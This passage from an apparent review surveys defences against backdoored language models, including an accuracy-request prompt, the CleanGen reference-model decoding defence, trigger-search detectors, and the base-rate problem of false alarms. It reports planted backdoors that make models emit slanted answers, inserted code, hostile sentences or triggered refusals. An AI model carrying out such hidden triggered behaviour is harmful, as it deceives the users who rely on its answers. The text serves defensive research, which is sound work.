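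Yan and colleagues tried a shorter addition, a sentence asking the model to answer accurately and without bias. On Alpaca, it had almost no effect on the slanted answers and only a modest effect on the inserted code. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, it reduced negative answers about the politician from 29% to 12%, still well above the 0.5% from a clean model. Such a request can only help if the model follows instructions well, and Alpaca also tended to ignore the attacker's instruction when someone typed it openly.

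### Comparison with a second model

CleanGen checks a suspect model's output during generation by comparing its next-token probabilities with those of a second model, the reference, given the same text. When the suspect model assigns a token a far higher probability than the reference does, CleanGen replaces that token. For example, if a triggered prompt makes the suspect model begin a refusal that is very unlikely under the reference, CleanGen replaces the opening tokens and prevents the refusal from starting.

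This defence was the only one that worked well in He and colleagues' tests on BLOOM. The average ASR over twelve languages fell to 0% for the hostile sentence and the brand name, to 1.0% for refusals in English, and to about 2.4% for refusals in the language of the question. The method doesn't need to recognise the trigger, so it should also work for triggers that add no odd words to the text. Liu and colleagues report that a decoding defence of this kind weakened their emotional backdoor when it used a clean reference model trained for the same task, while word filtering and clustering left the ASR high.

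CleanGen needs a reference model that the developer can trust, which is hard to find. He and colleagues trained theirs on a clean version of the same data, and they point out that a developer who had such a model would have little reason to train on doubtful data. They also tested reference models that had their own backdoors. CleanGen still removed the suspect model's hostile sentence, but the reference model's planted refusals appeared on 60.8% of prompts containing its trigger in one test and 55.3% in another.

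These tests suggest that using two untrusted models to check each other for backdoors works in only one direction, and probably not at all if both learned the same backdoor from the same public dataset. A smaller or older model from a trusted source might be a more realistic reference, but its predictions would also differ from the suspect model's for reasons unrelated to a backdoor, and the tests on BLOOM don't show how much that would damage ordinary answers. CleanGen also needs the model's token probabilities, so a customer who receives only finished text can't use it.

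### What the tests leave out

In nearly all of these experiments, the people testing a defence had planted the backdoor themselves. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they obtained their figures by assuming the attack technique was known. Wan and colleagues note that a real developer would have to decide how much accuracy to give up without knowing whether there is an attack.

Researchers can also tune a detector to the attacks they will test it on. Raghuram and colleagues criticise competitions that give entrants examples of clean models and of models poisoned with the same or similar attacks as those in the final test. They argue that a defender who has models known to be clean could use one of them. Their own detector does not rely on such examples, but it still assumes that the trigger is a word or phrase.

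Several detectors search for an input that makes a suspect model misbehave. In their 2026 review, Liu and colleagues cite an evaluation in which the performance of such methods varied substantially with the strength of the backdoor, the number of training iterations and the benchmark's default settings. A detector that scores well on a standard benchmark may therefore do worse on a backdoor trained differently. Raghuram and colleagues add that searching for a trigger phrase one word at a time may fail in language models, because part of a trigger often has little effect.

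Liu and colleagues describe two newer detectors. One compares a model's written reasoning with its final answer, and the other looks for poisoned examples whose responses are unusually similar to one another. The second should work better against backdoors that produce a fixed message than against those that slant answers, because slanted answers differ from question to question. Liu and colleagues conclude that most detectors still depend on a local oddity, a large change in output, or a trigger pattern that someone can reconstruct.

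False alarms matter more in practice than in these experiments, where some of the models are always poisoned. Suppose a detector flags 95% of backdoored models and 5% of clean ones, and one model in a thousand has a backdoor. Out of 100,000 models, it would flag 95 with a backdoor and almost 5,000 without one. An alarm would then justify a closer look at the training data, but the developer would still need to confirm it, for example by inserting the suspected trigger into ordinary inputs and counting how many answers change.
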